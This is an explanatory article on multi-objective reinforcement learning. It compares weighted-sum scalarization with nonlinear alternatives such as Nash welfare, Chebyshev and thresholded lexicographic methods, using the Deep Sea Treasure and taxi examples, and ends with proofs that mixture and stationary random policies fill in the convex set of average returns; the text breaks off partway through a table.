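# Linear versus nonlinear scalarization in multi-objective reinforcement learning

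## Rewards with several parts, and two ways to turn them into one number

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a computer program, to make a sequence of decisions. Each time the agent acts, its environment changes and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the step was. Over many attempts, the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever earns the most reward. Multi-objective reinforcement learning replaces the single number with several, one for each thing the designer cares about, such as speed and safety, or the benefit to each of several users.

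A reward with several parts doesn't always rank the agent's options, since the faster option may be less safe. Someone has to supply a scalarization function, which turns a list of values into one number. A linear function, the simplest kind, multiplies each objective's value by a fixed weight and adds the results. Nonlinear functions can favour balance between the objectives or protect the worst-off user. The choice matters because standard reinforcement learning theory assumes a single reward that adds up over time, and a nonlinear function generally breaks that assumption.

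### A single reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

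R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. When runs have a fixed end, researchers often leave the discount out. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. The value V(s) of a state s is the expected return from that state onwards, and for a stationary policy (one that looks only at the current state) it satisfies the Bellman equation:

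V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here r is the reward of the next step, s′ is the state that step leads to, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. A state's value is the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This relation makes large problems manageable because an algorithm can start with rough guesses and correct each state's value using the values of the states that can follow it, without listing whole runs.

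The equation relies on rewards that add up. Suppose an agent reaches a state with 7 points and can continue in ways that bring 3 or 5 more. The totals are 10 and 12. Had it arrived with 100 points, they would be 103 and 105. Past points add the same amount to both totals, so the agent can pick the better continuation by looking only at its current state. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) stress in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that the standard algorithms depend on this additivity.

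Summing rewards is standard, and most algorithms assume it, but it is not strictly necessary. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the Bellman equation to the fact that a discounted sum can be computed recursively, one reward at a time, and derives similar equations for other quantities that can be computed recursively. One is the discounted maximum, which is the larger of the first reward and the discounted maximum of the rest.

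Policies differ in two respects that will matter later. A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty, while a stochastic policy draws its action at random with set odds. Separately, a stationary policy bases its choice, or its odds, on the current state alone, while a history-dependent policy also takes account of what happened earlier in the run. The usual summary of that history is the accumulated reward, the total collected so far. (A mixture policy is a special kind of random policy: it draws one of several fixed policies at the start of a run and follows it throughout.)

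A classical theorem guarantees that with a single additive reward, discounted over an infinite horizon, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, so neither randomness nor memory can improve on it. This can fail with several rewards, and then it matters which kinds of policy the user will accept. Roijers and colleagues give the example of medical treatment, where choosing a patient's therapy at random may be inappropriate however good the average result is.

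### Several rewards

A multi-objective MDP differs from an ordinary MDP only in that each step gives a vector of rewards instead of a single number. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of planning a journey. A car may be faster and more comfortable than the subway, but it costs more and, in a city prone to congestion, is less reliable.

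Suppose a commuter cares about speed and thrift, and each leg of a trip earns points for both. Cycling to the station earns (1, 3) and the train ride earns (5, 2), so without discounting the whole trip has the return vector (6, 5). The other options are the car at (8, 2), the bus at (3, 7) and a taxi at (7, 1).

The commuter can discard the taxi at once, because it is slower and more expensive than the car. In general, one outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that no available outcome dominates, here the car, train and bus. Dominance cannot rank these three, because each is worse than each of the others on at least one objective.

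A scalarization function u combines the objectives into one number. Many papers call it a utility function, or a welfare function when the objectives stand for people. Most of the literature requires only that u be monotonically increasing, so that more of any objective never lowers the score. Four such functions recur.

The weighted sum is w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, with positive weights that add up to 1. It fits best where objectives have prices. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine that yields several minerals. Once the market price of each is known, the value of the output is a weighted sum. For the commuter, the train scores highest with equal weights, the car with a weight of 0.8 on speed, and the bus with 0.8 on thrift.

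The minimum, min(v₁, …, vₙ), scores an outcome by its worst objective. When the objectives are different people's welfare, this is called egalitarian welfare. The minimum ignores improvements in any other objective, so (8, 2) and (2, 2) receive the same score.

Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the objectives, (v₁ × … × vₙ)^(1/n). For positive values, it ranks outcomes in the same order as the plain product or the sum of the logarithms. The same gain raises the score more when it goes to an objective with a lower value, and a zero on any objective makes the whole score zero. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out the practical advantage that rescaling one objective, such as by counting money in cents rather than dollars, does not change which outcome ranks first. With a weighted sum, the same rescaling can change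 which outcome ranks first unless the weights are adjusted to match.

The Chebyshev function measures how far an outcome v falls short of a reference point p, an optimistic target such as the best attainable value of each objective. The distance is the largest weighted gap, max wᵢ|pᵢ − vᵢ|, and the agent tries to maximize a score equal to its negative. Roijers and colleagues also subtract a tiny multiple of the summed gaps from the score, so that progress on any objective raises it at least slightly.

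| Trip | (Speed, thrift) | Weighted sum, equal weights | Minimum | Nash welfare | Chebyshev distance to (8, 7), equal weights (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | (8, 2) | 5.0 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Train | (6, 5) | 5.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Bus | (3, 7) | 5.0 | 3 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Taxi | (7, 1) | 4.0 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

All four agree on the train, which does fairly well on both counts. They disagree when an outcome is lopsided. Fan and colleagues compare a policy that gives two users 10 and 0 with one that gives them 4 each. Equal weights favour the first because its total is 10 rather than 8, while the minimum and Nash welfare favour the second.

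Three of the four belong to one family, the generalized mean ((v₁ᵖ + … + vₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p), where the exponent p (unrelated to the reference point) controls how much the low values count. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses this family. The generalized mean is the ordinary average at p = 1, approaches Nash welfare as p falls to 0, and approaches the minimum as p goes to negative infinity. A designer who wants some fairness can therefore choose from a continuous range of p, but Kim, Moondra and colleagues warn that a small change in p can produce a dramatically different policy.

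### Averaging first or scalarizing first

So far each trip has had one certain outcome. Outcomes usually depend partly on chance, so the same policy produces different return vectors on different runs. To score the policy, we must average over runs and apply u, and either step can come first.

The scalarized expected return (SER) averages the return vector first and then applies the function:

SER = u(E[R])

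The expected scalarized return (ESR) applies the function to each run's return vector and then averages the results:

ESR = E[u(R)]

If u is a weighted sum, the order makes no difference, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages:

u(E[R]) = w·E[R] = E[w·R] = E[u(R)]

Linearity also lets the designer move the weights inside the sum over time and replace each reward vector r with the single number w·r. The result is an ordinary MDP, with the usual Bellman equation and an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. This is the main technical argument for linear scalarization, and a strong one.

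With a nonlinear u the two criteria can prefer different policies. For many of the functions in use there is at least a fixed relation between them. A function is concave if the score of the average of two vectors is never below the average of their two scores. Jensen's inequality extends this from two vectors to any probability distribution, so for concave u:

E[u(R)] ≤ u(E[R])

If the scalarization function is concave, a policy's ESR is at most its SER. The weighted sum, the minimum, the geometric mean and the negative of the Chebyshev distance are all concave, but the plain product is not. For example, a policy that yields (0, 0) or (2, 2) with equal probability has an average outcome of (1, 1), so under the product its SER is 1, but its ESR is the average of 0 and 4, which is 2. This matters for Nash welfare, which can be written as either the product or the geometric mean. The two are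 interchangeable under SER because they rank average outcomes in the same order, but they are different objectives under ESR.

Which criterion is right depends on how the policy will be used. In the commuter example from Hayes and colleagues, SER fits if the employer is flexible, because an early day makes up for a late one and the long-run average is what counts. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to succeed by itself, so ESR fits. Roijers and colleagues had earlier made a similar distinction: SER suits a policy that serves the same user many times, with returns that accumulate, and ESR suits one that serves each user once, as with a patient's course of treatment. The environment does not determine the criterion. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) observe in *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the system designer chooses it, and they view the discount factor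 the same way.

A third option is to apply the function to each step's reward before adding the rewards up. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this the return of scalarized rewards. It restores an ordinary MDP even for nonlinear u, but it usually changes the problem being solved. In an example from Roijers and colleagues, an agent receives (0, 3) and then (3, 0), and its reference point is (3, 3). The total equals the reference point, so its Chebyshev score is 0. Scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03, because each step alone falls 3 short of the reference point on one objective.

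Step-by-step scoring is right where the harm occurs step by step. Mertens and colleagues illustrate this with workers who handle toxic substances. A single large dose can injure someone within a day, while smaller doses do damage through their total over a month or their average over years. The function has to be applied at a different point for each effect, and a responsible employer would have to consider all of them at once. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with a method that allows one nonlinear function inside the average and another outside it.

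### Who needs a scalarization function, and when

Roijers and colleagues describe three scenarios in which there is reason to keep the rewards separate. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Roijers and colleagues take this to imply that any multi-objective problem can be converted into a single-objective one in two steps: choose a scalarization function, then construct an MDP with additive rewards whose expected return equals the scalarized value. In each of their scenarios, one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

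In the first case, the weights are unknown during learning. For example, a public transport system has to trade travel time against pollution. Both have a monetary price, but the price of pollution credits changes daily, and recomputing the plan every day may take too long. It is then better to compute in advance a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible price, and to pick the one that fits the day's price each morning.

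In the second case, the weights are hard to specify at any time. A new train line would make the transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view, and the members of the committee that must decide disagree. People find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. So rather than have the committee try to price the view, perhaps by the fall in nearby house prices, the algorithm should produce the alternatives and let the committee choose. The scalarization function is then only implicit in the committee's choice. Hayes and colleagues have since added variants in which the agent learns the user's preferences by asking, the preferences change over time, or the user reviews the choice before the policy runs. They also object to the common practice of adjusting a single reward by trial and error until the behaviour looks acceptable, partly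 because it leaves engineers to make trade-offs that, for example, a government should make.

In the third scenario, the function and its weights are known from the start, and the agent needs only one policy. If the function is linear, the conversion works. If it is nonlinear, the first step is complete but the second may fail, because the scalarized returns no longer add up over time and the best policy may have to be stochastic or history-dependent. Including the agent's history in the state sometimes restores additivity, but it can create so many states that the problem remains intractable.

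## Deep Sea Treasure: outcomes that no weighted sum selects

A weighted sum keeps reinforcement learning simple, but it cannot select some undominated outcomes, whatever the weights. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives a small example. An autonomous taxi serves two neighbourhoods, A and B. It starts in A with three time intervals left before it must recharge. A ride within a neighbourhood takes one interval and earns one point for that neighbourhood. Driving empty from A to B also takes one interval but earns nothing.

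The taxi can stay in A and give three rides, for a total of (3, 0). It can drive straight to B and give two rides there, for (0, 2). Or it can give one ride in A, drive to B and give one there, for (1, 1). None of these totals dominates another.

Suppose the operator wants both neighbourhoods served, and looks for weights that make the taxi choose (1, 1). If A gets weight w and B gets 1 − w, the scores are:

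- (3, 0) scores 3w
- (1, 1) scores w + (1 − w) = 1
- (0, 2) scores 2(1 − w)

For (1, 1) to beat (3, 0), w must be below 1/3, and for it to beat (0, 2), w must be above 1/2, so no weight selects it. It comes closest at w = 0.4, where it scores 1 and the two lopsided outcomes tie at 1.2. At any other weight, one of them scores more than 1.2. Nash welfare selects the balanced outcome because (1, 1) scores 1 and the other two score 0.

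### The sliding line

The same thing happens whenever the outcomes have a certain shape. If we plot each outcome as a point, with one objective on each axis, all points with the same score under a given pair of weights lie on a straight line. Higher scores correspond to parallel lines further up and to the right. Maximizing the weighted sum means sliding the line outwards and selecting the last available outcome it touches. Changing the weights changes only the slope of the line.

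The straight segment, or chord, from (3, 0) to (0, 2) passes through (1.2, 1.2), so (1, 1) lies below it. Whatever the tilt of the line, at least one end of the chord is still ahead of it when it reaches (1, 1), so the line never stops there.

The algebra is short. Suppose an outcome c lies below the chord between a and b, so that some point on the chord, λa + (1 − λ)b with λ between 0 and 1, is better than c on both objectives. Then for any positive weights w:

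w·c < λ(w·a) + (1 − λ)(w·b) ≤ max(w·a, w·b)

The first step holds because the point on the chord is better than c on every objective. The second holds because an average cannot exceed the larger of the two numbers averaged. So for any choice of weights, at least one of a and b outscores c. For the taxi, λ is 0.4 and the middle expression equals 1.2 whatever the weights, which is where the earlier figure came from.

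With three objectives, the line becomes a plane, and the chord can become a flat face joining three or more outcomes. The inequality still holds with an average of several outcomes instead of two. Conversely, at least for a finite set, if no average of other outcomes dominates an outcome, then some positive weights select it. Roijers and colleagues use "convex hull" to mean the set of policies that are optimal for some weights. This set is always a subset of the Pareto front and excludes the front's non-convex part.

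Whether missing these outcomes is a defect depends on what the user wants. Roijers and colleagues extend their mining example to three sites, one for each of two minerals and one with both. The owner prefers the mixed site because it at least partly satisfies clients with different interests. If that site is poor enough, it falls below the chord between the other two, and an owner who still prefers it cannot be using a weighted sum, even implicitly. An owner who cares only about the market value of the output loses nothing by using one, because at every possible price one of the other sites is worth more. The missing outcomes matter to people with nonlinear preferences, including anyone who wants balance for its own sake.

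### Ten treasures, two of them reachable

Optimization researchers knew about this geometry before it became an issue in reinforcement learning; Das and Dennis described the drawbacks of weighted sums in 1997. Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* that multi-objective learning systems should produce a set of policies approximating the whole front, and that scalarization, the common technique, has fundamental limitations as a way of finding them. They supported the argument with three new test problems whose Pareto fronts are known, so researchers can count exactly what a learner has missed.

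Deep Sea Treasure became the standard test problem. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) traces it to the 2008 paper, while *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem* (Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues, 2021) credits a longer 2011 paper by Vamplew's group. A submarine starts in the top left corner of a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep. On each step it moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into the edge or the seabed leaves it where it is. Nothing is random. Each step subtracts one point from the time objective. Each column holds one treasure, the run ends when the submarine reaches one, and the more valuable treasures are further away.

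The table lists the quickest trip to each treasure in the original version. The last column gives the treasure value a trip of that length would need to lie on the chord between the first and last trips.

| Steps | Treasure | Treasure needed to lie on the chord |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 3 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | 89.8 |
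| 17 | 74 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | 124 |

All ten trips are undominated, because each longer trip ends at a more valuable treasure. But the eight in the middle lie far below the chord, so no weights select them. A weighted sum in effect subtracts a fixed number of treasure points for each step. If that number is less than about 6.8 (123 extra points divided by 18 extra steps), the submarine should go to the 124, and if it is more, the submarine should take the 1 directly below it.

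This result depends on the treasure values. Cassimon and colleagues point out that some later papers changed them to make the front convex, which lets weighted sums do much better. According to its documentation, MO-Gymnasium, the current standard software library, also uses a convex map by default in *Deep-Sea-Treasure*, with a top treasure of 23.7, and offers the concave map as an option. A report that a linear method "solved" Deep Sea Treasure is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the map.

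Cassimon and colleagues also consider the original problem too easy to represent practical ones. The submarine can occupy only 60 squares, so a table of about 240 numbers can store a value for every action in every square. This seems a fair criticism of the problem as a test of learning algorithms, but it does not affect the argument about weights, which would apply equally to an agent that knew the whole map.

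### Small changes in the weights, large changes in the policy

A designer who wants a trip of moderate length might start with a weight of 0.1 on treasure and 0.9 on time. The submarine then takes the nearest treasure, which is worth 1. If the designer raises the treasure weight to 0.2, the submarine travels 19 steps to the treasure worth 124. A weight of 0.15 also leads to the 124, while 0.12 leads to the 1. The switch happens at 18/141, or about 0.128, and no weight makes the submarine choose a treasure between those two.

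Each trip's score is a linear function of the treasure weight w. The nearest treasure scores 2w − 1, the farthest 143w − 19, and the 50-point treasure 64w − 14. The best policy at each w is the one with the highest score. Where the lines for the nearest and farthest treasures cross, both trips score about −0.74, while the 50-point trip scores −5.8 and trails by even more at every other weight. As w rises past the crossing point, the best policy switches directly from the nearest treasure to the farthest, so no weight selects the outcomes under the chord.

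In *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé trained a separate agent for each of eleven pairs of weights, spaced 0.1 apart, and saw this jump. Seven neighbouring pairs gave one answer and the remaining four gave the other. Their agents used a discount factor of 0.9, which shrinks the value of distant treasure and moves the switch to a treasure weight of about 0.303. That predicts the same seven-to-four split, with weights from 0.4 to 1 on one side and weights from 0 to 0.3 on the other.

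Even when the front is convex, evenly spaced weights may not produce evenly spaced outcomes. *SURFACE* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the weights to approach a desired spread of outcomes. In a test with weighted sums on MO-Gymnasium's Deep Sea Treasure, the typical distance from points on the true front to the nearest outcome found was 0.077 with evenly spaced weights and 0.026 with this method. Better-chosen weights can help find only those outcomes that some weights select. The original map has two such outcomes, and almost any two weightings will find both if they lie on either side of the point where the selected outcome switches.

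Dornheim lists the sudden jump as one of three practical drawbacks of linear methods, along with missing balanced solutions and behaving suboptimally for the given preference. Because of the jump, a designer who tunes weights by trial and error may see only the two extremes and could easily conclude that there are no compromises between them, although the environment has eight.

### Two rules that can reach the middle

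Using a nonlinear function is not enough to solve the problem. Suppose the submarine has air for 20 steps and the second objective is the number of steps left on arrival. Nash welfare, the product of the two objectives, is then highest for the 50-point treasure (50 × 6 = 300). With air for 25 steps, it is highest for the 124-point treasure (124 × 6 = 744). In each case it selects one outcome, and it has no parameter the user can change to select another. Reaching the whole front requires a family of functions with adjustable parameters.

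Chebyshev scalarization is one such family. The submarine's reference point is the best value of each objective taken separately, 124 points of treasure in 1 step. The 50-point trip falls short of it by 74 points and 13 steps. With a weight of 13/87 on treasure and 74/87 on time, both weighted gaps are about 11.1. Another trip can have a smaller maximum gap only if both of its gaps are smaller, which means more than 50 points in fewer than 14 steps. Such a trip would dominate this one, and none exists, so the 50-point trip has the smallest maximum gap and is selected.

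The same construction works for any undominated outcome, whatever the shape of the front. For the taxi, with (3, 2) as the reference point, any weight on A between 0.25 and 0.5 selects (1, 1). Geometrically, the Chebyshev function replaces the sliding straight line with a right-angled corner, which can fit into a dent in the front. Roijers and colleagues cite a proof by Perny and Weng that every policy on the Pareto front is optimal for some Chebyshev weights.

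The user still has to find those weights, and the ranges can be narrow. In the original units, the 24-point trip is selected only when the treasure weight is between 0.100 and 0.115, and any weight above 0.265 selects the 124-point trip. Most of the difficulty comes from the units, since the treasure gaps run up to 123 and the time gaps only to 18. Dividing each gap by the maximum for its objective moves the range for the 24-point trip to between 0.43 and 0.47, which is still narrow but is where a user is more likely to look. A learning agent also doesn't know the reference point in advance. Van Moffaert and colleagues used the best value seen so far on each objective plus a small constant, so the reference point moves as the agent explores.

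In thresholded lexicographic ordering, the user sets a minimum for every objective except the last instead of assigning weights. The agent treats any value above a minimum as equal to the minimum, compares actions on the first objective, and moves to the next only to break ties. Once all the minimums are met, it maximizes the last objective. In Deep Sea Treasure, the user might ask for at least 20 points and then the shortest trip. A shorter trip cannot make up for missing the 20-point minimum. Four treasures qualify, and the agent chooses the 24-point one because it is the quickest to reach. Any threshold above 16 and up to 24 selects the same treasure, and each of the ten trips has its own range of thresholds that selects it.

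This is often a more natural way to state a preference than a pair of weights. It has a restriction, though: Dornheim notes that methods of this kind need runs of finite length, and that any reward with a threshold must be zero until the final step. Treasure meets that condition. (A later section takes up what goes wrong when chance affects the outcome.)

### What learning agents found

Van Moffaert and colleagues were the first to use the Chebyshev function in reinforcement learning. They adapted Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action in each state. Their version keeps a separate estimate for every objective and scalarizes the estimates whenever the agent chooses an action. Across all the weights, the linear agents found 2 of the 10 trips and the Chebyshev agents found 8. On a harder problem, in which an underpowered car must escape a valley while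 minimizing time, acceleration and reversing, the linear agents found 25 undominated policies and the Chebyshev agents found 38.

Some of the variety behind the figure of 8 must have come from the way the agents learned, perhaps from the moving reference point, rather than from the function they were supposed to maximize. Exact scoring of the discounted trips, with the paper's eleven weights and its constant of 4 added to the reference point, gives five different winners. In a separate test with one fixed pair of weights, a single Chebyshev agent collected six different optimal trips, although a fixed Chebyshev score has only one best trip at those weights. Van Moffaert and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a robot that cannot be retrained repeatedly would have several policies to choose from.

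A retest in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) supports the same conclusion. It used the same algorithm, discount factor, constant and spacing of weights, but trained each agent for 400,000 steps. The linear agents again ended with 2 trips. The Chebyshev agents ended with 3, usually the two extremes and one other. They had found more during training but did not keep them. The experiments confirm the geometric limit on weighted sums, but leave the practical value of this Chebyshev learner in doubt. The Chebyshev function can select any of the trips, but an agent that applies it to estimates at each square may not find the trip that the function ranks first.

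Shah and Jeewa also ran Pareto Q-learning, which keeps a set of undominated value vectors for each action without scalarizing them. It found 9 of the 10 trips, which make up the entire Pareto front at a discount factor of 0.9. After discounting, the remaining trip, to the 24-point treasure, is worth 6.78 for a time penalty of 7.46. The 16-point trip dominates it, at 6.89 for 6.13. This probably also explains why the agents in the 2013 experiments almost never went to the 24-point treasure. Finer spacing of the weights would not have helped, though Van Moffaert and colleagues blamed the coarse spacing.

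Hypervolume, the usual summary measure, can be high even when a method misses many of the outcomes on the front. It is the area between the outcomes a method has found and a fixed, poor reference point, and larger is better. In Shah and Jeewa's experiment, the linear agents found only the two extreme trips but scored 778, which is 97% of the full front's 802.

The ranking reversed in Shah and Jeewa's other environment, where an agent moves through four rooms collecting three kinds of shapes and nobody knows the true front. The linear agents reached a hypervolume of 71, against 49 for the Chebyshev agents, and found more undominated outcomes. Pareto Q-learning could not handle the number of states. Evidently, a method that can in principle reach every part of a front may still find less of it in a given amount of training.

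Thresholds succeed most clearly on the original map. Dornheim's method, gTLO, trains one neural network that takes the threshold as an input, so a single training run yields a policy for every threshold. The agent saw only an image of the grid, which is harder to learn from than coordinates. Over ten runs of 250,000 steps, gTLO found 98% of the trips on average, missing only the 2-point and 3-point treasures, each in one run. A linear network found only the two trips at the extremes of the front in every run. An earlier thresholded method, which trains a separate network for each threshold, found 66%, even though Dornheim used knowledge of the true front to place its thresholds. With its shared network, gTLO first found the full front after 61,000 steps on average, compared with about 142,000 for a version of it with separate networks.

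Dornheim then tried the methods on a simulated factory process in which a press draws a sheet of steel into a cup. The objectives were even walls and low material use, and the front had many more points. The linear method's solutions clustered near the two ends of the front and left the middle empty, even in a run extended to 10,000 episodes, whereas gTLO covered the range well with 2,500. The gap therefore also occurs outside toy problems with hand-picked treasure values.

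More recent work has tried to make the Chebyshev function easier to learn with. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that take the user's preferences as input, compares several scalarizations, of which a smoothed Chebyshev function gave the most robust hypervolume on highly non-convex fronts. The smoothed function has an extra setting that controls how sharp the corner is. It still depends on an estimated reference point, for which the benchmark uses the same moving target as the 2013 paper.

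All of this assumes that the agent must follow a deterministic policy. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* states that linear scalarization cannot find deterministic policies whose expected returns lie in concave regions of the front. If the submarine may instead choose at random between the nearest and the farthest treasure, its average outcome can lie anywhere on the chord between those two outcomes, which runs above the outcomes of the eight trips that the weights cannot select.

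## Mixing and alternating between policies: when the missing outcomes stop mattering

The taxi can use chance in the same way as the submarine. Suppose it draws a random number before each shift. With probability 0.4 it stays in A and earns (3, 0), and otherwise it drives straight to B and earns (0, 2). Its average return is:

0.4 × (3, 0) + 0.6 × (0, 2) = (1.2, 1.2)

This beats (1, 1) for both neighbourhoods, as does staying in A with any probability strictly between 1/3 and 1/2. No weights could select (1, 1), and it was undominated only because the taxi had to follow a deterministic policy.

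The taxi is now following a mixture policy, an idea that Roijers and colleagues credit to a 2009 paper by Vamplew, Dazeley, Barker and Kelarev. A mixture's average return is the average of its component policies' returns, weighted by the probability of choosing each policy.

So a user who judges policies by their average returns (the SER criterion) and accepts randomized ones doesn't need the outcomes below the chord. The geometric argument against weighted sums is much weaker for that user.

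### Taking turns instead of tossing a coin

An agent with memory can get a similar effect without randomness. The standard example comes from White's *Multi-objective infinite-horizon discounted Markov decision processes* (1982). Roijers and colleagues use a version with one state, where the agent chooses forever among three actions with rewards (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1).

Always taking the third action earns 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) on each objective. Always taking the first earns (3/(1 − γ), 0), and always taking the second earns (0, 3/(1 − γ)). None of these three policies dominates another, but the third lies below the chord between the other two, so it is not optimal under any choice of weights.

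Now let the agent alternate between the first two actions, starting with the first. The first objective gets 3 points on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and the second gets 3 points on the steps in between:

- First objective: 3 + 3γ² + 3γ⁴ + … = 3/(1 − γ²)
- Second objective: 3γ + 3γ³ + 3γ⁵ + … = 3γ/(1 − γ²)

Since 1 − γ² = (1 − γ)(1 + γ), alternating gives the second objective a higher return than the third action does when 3γ/(1 + γ) > 1, which means γ > 0.5. It always gives the first objective a higher return. With γ = 0.9, the returns are about (15.8, 14.2) for alternating and (10, 10) for the third action.

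An alternating policy is deterministic but history-dependent, because the agent has to know which action it took last. With a single additive reward, this kind of memory never helps. Here the alternating policy dominates "always take the third action", and no deterministic stationary policy does.

The threshold of 0.5 applies only to strict alternation. An agent could instead take the first action once and the second ever after, which earns (3, 3γ/(1 − γ)) and dominates the third action for any γ between 1/3 and 2/3. Below 1/3 no deterministic sequence works, because whichever objective first receives zero reward cannot make up the loss later.

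In a repeated game with patient enough players, a fixed sequence of actions can produce exactly any discounted average that randomizing could. *Refundable Deposits* (2026), a paper on cooperation in such games, attributes this result to Sorin (1986). A discount factor of at least 1 − 1/L is enough, where L is the number of corners of the set of possible payoffs. For mixing two actions, L is 2 and the bound is 0.5.

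With two actions, the agent tracks the share of the remaining discounted time that must still go to the first action. It takes that action whenever the share is at least 1 − γ, the weight of the current step, and otherwise takes the second. If γ = 0.5 and the two actions should have equal shares, the agent takes the first action once and the second forever, which earns exactly (3, 3), compared with (2, 2) for the third action.

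An agent without memory can choose its action at random at each step. With γ = 0.9, if it chooses the first action with probability 0.526 and the second otherwise, its average return is (15.8, 14.2), the same as from alternating. A mixture that chooses one action at the start with the same probabilities and repeats it forever also has this average return.

These three policies have the same SER under any scalarization function, but their individual runs are very different. Alternating earns (15.8, 14.2) every time, while the mixture earns either (30, 0) or (0, 30). Tossing a coin at every step gives a standard deviation of 3.4 points on each objective, compared with 15.0 for the mixture and 0 for alternating.

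### Why the average returns form a convex set

The step-by-step coin matches alternation because both take the first action equally often when early steps are given more weight in the count. The same reasoning works with many states. For finitely many states and actions and an infinite discounted horizon, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the average return vectors of all stationary policies, including random ones, form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points, so its front has no dents. Every undominated average return is therefore optimal for some weights.

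The shorter of their two proofs uses visitation frequencies. Let x(s, a) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s:

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The policy's average return depends only on these shares:

V = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

This formula is linear in x, so averaging the frequencies of two policies also averages their returns. We still need to show that some stationary policy has the averaged frequencies.

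Frequencies must satisfy a conservation rule. The time spent in a state s′ has to equal the contribution from runs that start there plus the contribution from arrivals. If μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, then:

Σₐ x(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The last sum runs over all states s and actions a. Because the equation is linear, the average of two sets of frequencies that satisfy it also satisfies it. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy it are the frequencies of a stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for that state. If the total is zero, the agent never visits the state and its choice there doesn't matter. The policy with the averaged frequencies earns the average of the two original returns, so the set of achievable returns is convex.

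The conservation rule also holds for history-dependent policies, so a stationary random policy can match the average return of any of them, just as the coin-flipping policy matched the alternating one.

The matching policy is usually not the plain average of the two policies' action probabilities. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) gives the correct probabilities for two policies that differ in one state, when returns are measured as long-run averages per step. Suppose the agent spends 50% of its time in that state under the first policy and 10% under the second. To get a return halfway between theirs, it has to choose the first policy's action in that state five times out of six. The agent comes back to the state after 2 steps on average if it takes the first policy's action and after 10 if it takes the second's,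 so five short loops take as much time as one long one.

Little of this was new in 2023. Kallenberg had proved in 1983 that the set of visitation frequencies is convex, as part of the theory of constrained decision processes, where an agent maximizes one reward while keeping others within limits. According to Roijers and colleagues, *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (Feinberg and Shwartz, 1995) showed that with M constraints the agent needs to act at random at most M times and can then follow a deterministic stationary policy. For environments without random transitions, *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (2025) proves that the average payoffs of randomized strategies are exactly the weighted averages of the payoffs of deterministic ones.

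Lu and colleagues acknowledge the older work on constrained problems, but they present their theorem as correcting a belief, held for more than a decade, that the set of returns has an irregular shape. They cite Roijers and colleagues among those who held it. That seems a little unfair, since the survey by Roijers and colleagues already concludes that the policies found by weighted sums are enough if the user accepts mixtures of them. Lu and colleagues add a proof that stationary policies can achieve the same returns as these mixtures, so the agent doesn't have to follow one policy from the mixture for a whole run.

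### Two states and four corners

Lu and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an environment with two states and two actions, a and b. In state 0, action a earns (1, 5) and b earns (5, 1). In state 1, a earns (10, 1) and b earns (5, 2). Under either action, the agent stays in its current state with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to the other state. The discount factor is 0.5.

Let p be the probability of taking a in state 0, and q the probability of taking it in state 1. Solving the Bellman equation for an agent that starts in state 0 gives:

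V = (10 − 6p + 2.5q, 2.5 + 6p − 0.5q)

There are four deterministic policies:

| Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Average return from state 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a | b | (4, 8.5) |
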